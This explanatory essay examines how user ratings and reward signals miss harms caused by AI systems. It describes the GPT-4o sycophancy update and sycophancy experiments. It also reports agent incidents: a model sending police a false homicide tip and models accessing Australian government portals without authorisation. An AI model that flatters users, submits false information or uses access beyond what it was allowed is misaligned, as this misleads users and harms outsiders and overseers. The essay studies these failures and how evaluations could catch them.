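Developers also choose which tasks to give to agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that Claude's pull requests changed significantly more files than human ones, while those from Copilot and Cursor changed fewer, possibly because developers give Claude larger jobs. If they give Copilot small fixes in parts of a project that rarely change, its code will last even if it is ordinary.

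Rahman and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing pull requests of the same type, such as fixes or new features, within the same project. The supervised agents' lines still lasted longer, with a hazard ratio of 0.77. But two fixes in one project can differ greatly in difficulty, which the data don't record. To compare fairly how long the code lasts and how much reviewing it needs, projects would have to assign tasks to agents and people at random and count rejected patches as well as merged ones. Someone would still have to find out why some code lasted.

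## Effects on users and outside parties that ratings miss

Researchers can look up what happened to a line of code after a year, but nobody keeps a similar record of what people do with a chatbot's advice. The developer mostly learns whether users come back and whether they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI trained a model partly on those clicks and had to withdraw it within days.

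### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Late on April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

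OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.3 lower on users' clicks. If clicks get 25% of the weight, the honest answer still leads by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If a second change moves another 25% of the weight to a signal with the same bias as clicks, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and training favours it.

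The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. It did well on tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but there was no specific test for flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers' vague unease turned out to be a better warning than the trial with users. The trial measured clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model, so it relied on much the same immediate approval as the new reward signal and was unlikely to catch the problem.

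OpenAI's two accounts emphasise different causes. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, published three days later, it put more emphasis on the mix of reward signals and the missing test.

The second explanation fits the timing better. OpenAI could see within two days of the release that something was wrong, and some testers had noticed earlier, so a judge asking the right question could have caught the flattery without waiting for its effects. But neither account gives the weight of the click signal or reports a training run without it, so how much the signal contributed is uncertain. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still considers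 the clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Advice about somebody who isn't in the conversation

Flattery can also affect people who never use the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines advice about conflicts, where the other person in the conflict cannot rate the answer.

The researchers first checked how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models, which included GPT-5 and GPT-4o, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

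Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four posts and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of what the writer had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly told the model to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. According to the version posted in October 2025, 1,713 people signed up for this experiment, and the researchers turned away 881 who couldn't recall a conflict much like one of four examples.

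Participants then rated the answer, how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower these 1-to-7 ratings were after approving answers.

| Effect of approving answers | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
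| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In all three experiments, people preferred the answers that made them less willing to repair the relationship. Among the messages they wrote to the other person, 75% of those from people who had read disapproving answers contained an apology or admitted fault, compared with 50% from people who had read approving ones. In the second experiment, participants who were told that a human had written the answer trusted it more than those who were told an AI had, but it influenced both groups about equally.

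The preference for approving answers was slight. Going by the error margins in the third experiment, raters would score an approving answer higher than a disapproving one roughly 59% of the time, counting ties as half. Training on many such ratings would still push the model towards giving approving answers.

Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral adviser, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproving answers making people more apologetic. In the third experiment, the model giving disapproving answers did so no matter who had been at fault, so some participants may have felt pushed to apologise for things that weren't their fault. That experiment shows that the advice changed what people intended to do, but not that the approved group was making the worse decision. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined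 conflicts, where the forum had judged the writer to be wrong. The researchers did not check whether participants later apologised, or ask the other people involved how the conflicts turned out.

Hindsight feedback worked for shoppers because they found out that their television lacked 8K. A user who takes flattering advice may never discover what was wrong with it. If she doesn't apologise and her friend stops calling, she may decide that the friend was unreasonable and rate the advice even higher after six months. OpenAI's plan to count long-term satisfaction would help users who come to regret what they did, but it wouldn't count the friend's side. To include that, a judge would need to hear from the friend, or at least from a reader with no stake in the quarrel, like the forum's voters.

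### Four weeks with a chatbot

Cheng and colleagues measured people once, right after a conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

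The assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up, on average, lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever version they had.

The second result doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. The first result doesn't rule out small effects, because each voice or text group had about 327 people, and a simple comparison between two groups of that size would often miss a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Four weeks is also a short time for friendships to change.

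The study is still a reason not to treat use as a sign of benefit. A developer who wants to measure long-term satisfaction may count return visits because they are easy to record. But flattery made people more willing to return in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and in this study the people who used the chatbot most were doing worst. A reward for return visits could therefore favour flattery for longer than a reward for thumbs-up clicks would, and the developer still would not know whether users' lives had improved.

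### Outsiders who learned of it months later

Users can rate a model's actions, but outside parties affected by them generally can't. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information about one of them, though it had none. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

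Anthropic told the police about the false homicide tip on October 7, 81 days after its model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The company had taken more than two months to find the tip, and the police had marked it as spam without knowing where it came from. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a group of cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and says that the cases Anthropic has found had minimal real-world impact. This seems plausible for a tip that the police set aside, and Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that it didn't seem to divert police resources. But the police, quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*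 (2026), pointed out that homicide cases involve real victims and grieving families.

A similar delay followed a more serious incident in Australia. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that on June 18 an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says its models accessed Australian government sites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for this and for its response.

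According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the access. OpenAI noticed the access in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, while going through old records because of a different incident. It then took almost four more weeks to tell the government, by emailing a public inbox on September 10. Somebody read the email the next day, but the agency responsible for Medicare didn't ask OpenAI for details until September 22.

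Both actions would have looked harmless to a developer who scored them by waiting for complaints. The police didn't know that a model had contacted them, and the Australian government learned about its own portal from OpenAI. Extending the evaluation window to three months would have changed nothing by itself, because employees got the information by rereading records, which they could have done in June or July.

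The two incidents therefore differ from the copied tax calculation, which had caused no problems yet on the first day. The tip was already false when the model sent it. A judge reading the record that afternoon could have marked it down if asked to consider people outside the task. A judge who checked only whether the model had completed its example task would have seen that a form had been filled in and submitted.

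### How often this happens

These reports don't show how common such actions are, because an incident becomes public only if someone searches the records, recognises it and decides to publish it. The reported number of Australian government bodies involved grew as OpenAI's review went on, though the models may not have done anything new in that time. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number as four at the end of September. *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the company had given notice of a sixth site by October 10.

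Two Anthropic papers give figures from which a rate can be calculated, but the rate depends almost entirely on what the company counts. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Claude Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns models that got into other organisations' systems.

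| Records searched | Number | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of the UK test | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The first row is the only one where every run gave the model much the same opportunity. Even there, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35% because of chance alone. That rate is for a model with internet access, a hacking task and no cyber safeguards, so it is weak evidence about an agent that plans deliveries. The last row includes an enormous number of records in which the model probably couldn't reach the internet and so had no chance to affect anyone outside. A first scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million records, and the rate among those is 1 in 2.3 million.

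The first search also missed a set of records containing the fourth incident, which Anthropic found while preparing files for METR. The wider search found no further cases as severe as those four, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records, and a model may overlook the same things when reviewing records that it overlooks when acting as an agent. A month later, Anthropic reported its less severe cases, including the sensitive forms.

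To estimate how often agents affect outsiders, a developer would have to randomly sample ordinary runs in which the agent could reach other people, then have someone examine each run and contact the people involved. If one run in 10,000 harmed an outsider, the developer would need to sample about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one such run.

### A minute each from 100,000 people

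That kind of search looks for actions that somebody would recognise as an incident. Harm spread over many people may not involve any such action.

Suppose a city asks an agent to reduce the time its staff spend on parking permits. The agent adds a question to the renewal form, so residents now look up a number that the staff used to look up for them. The city saves 100 hours of staff time a year. Each of the 100,000 permit holders loses a minute:

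$$100{,}000 \times 1 \text{ minute} \approx 1{,}667 \text{ hours}$$

The change takes almost 17 times as much time from residents as it saves the staff. As with the delivery vans sent through one neighbourhood, nobody reports losing a minute. Suppose a different form would have saved the staff 90 hours without taking any time from residents. If the city scores both forms by staff time, training favours the first, which saves the staff 10 more hours but takes 1,667 from residents.

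The 100 hours of clerks' time saved, divided among 100,000 residents, is 3.6 seconds each, so the change is worth making only if residents' lost minutes matter less, on average, than 3.6 seconds of a clerk's time. Someone who fills in the form while waiting for a kettle to boil may lose nothing that matters, but the average already includes such people.

A judge needs instructions to count the extra time people spend on the form, and needs to know how many people fill it in and how much longer the new version takes them. The city already has the number of people, and a judge could guess the added time on the first day by reading the new question.

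Measuring the extra time would be fairly cheap. The city could give residents one of the two forms at random and time them. If completion times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, then to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra minute, using the same formula as for the billing patches, the city needs

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{5}{1}\right)^2 \approx 392$$

people for each version. Fewer than 800 residents would be enough to reveal a cost that none of the 100,000 would have reported.

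This stops being practical when the lost time is spread over many more people. A national website that delays each of 6 million people by one second also wastes 1,667 hours. With the same variation in completion times, detecting a one-second delay would take about 1.4 million people for each version. Spreading the same total delay over ten times as many people makes the required sample a hundred times larger. When the delay per person is very small, a judge would have to forecast it, for instance by counting the extra words each visitor has to read.

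Small harms also add up across actions, as in a theoretical case Christiano describes. If agents in various city offices make a hundred changes like the one to the parking form, each resident who uses all the services loses an hour and forty minutes a year. A judge who scores one change at a time and ignores any delay under five minutes would approve all of them.
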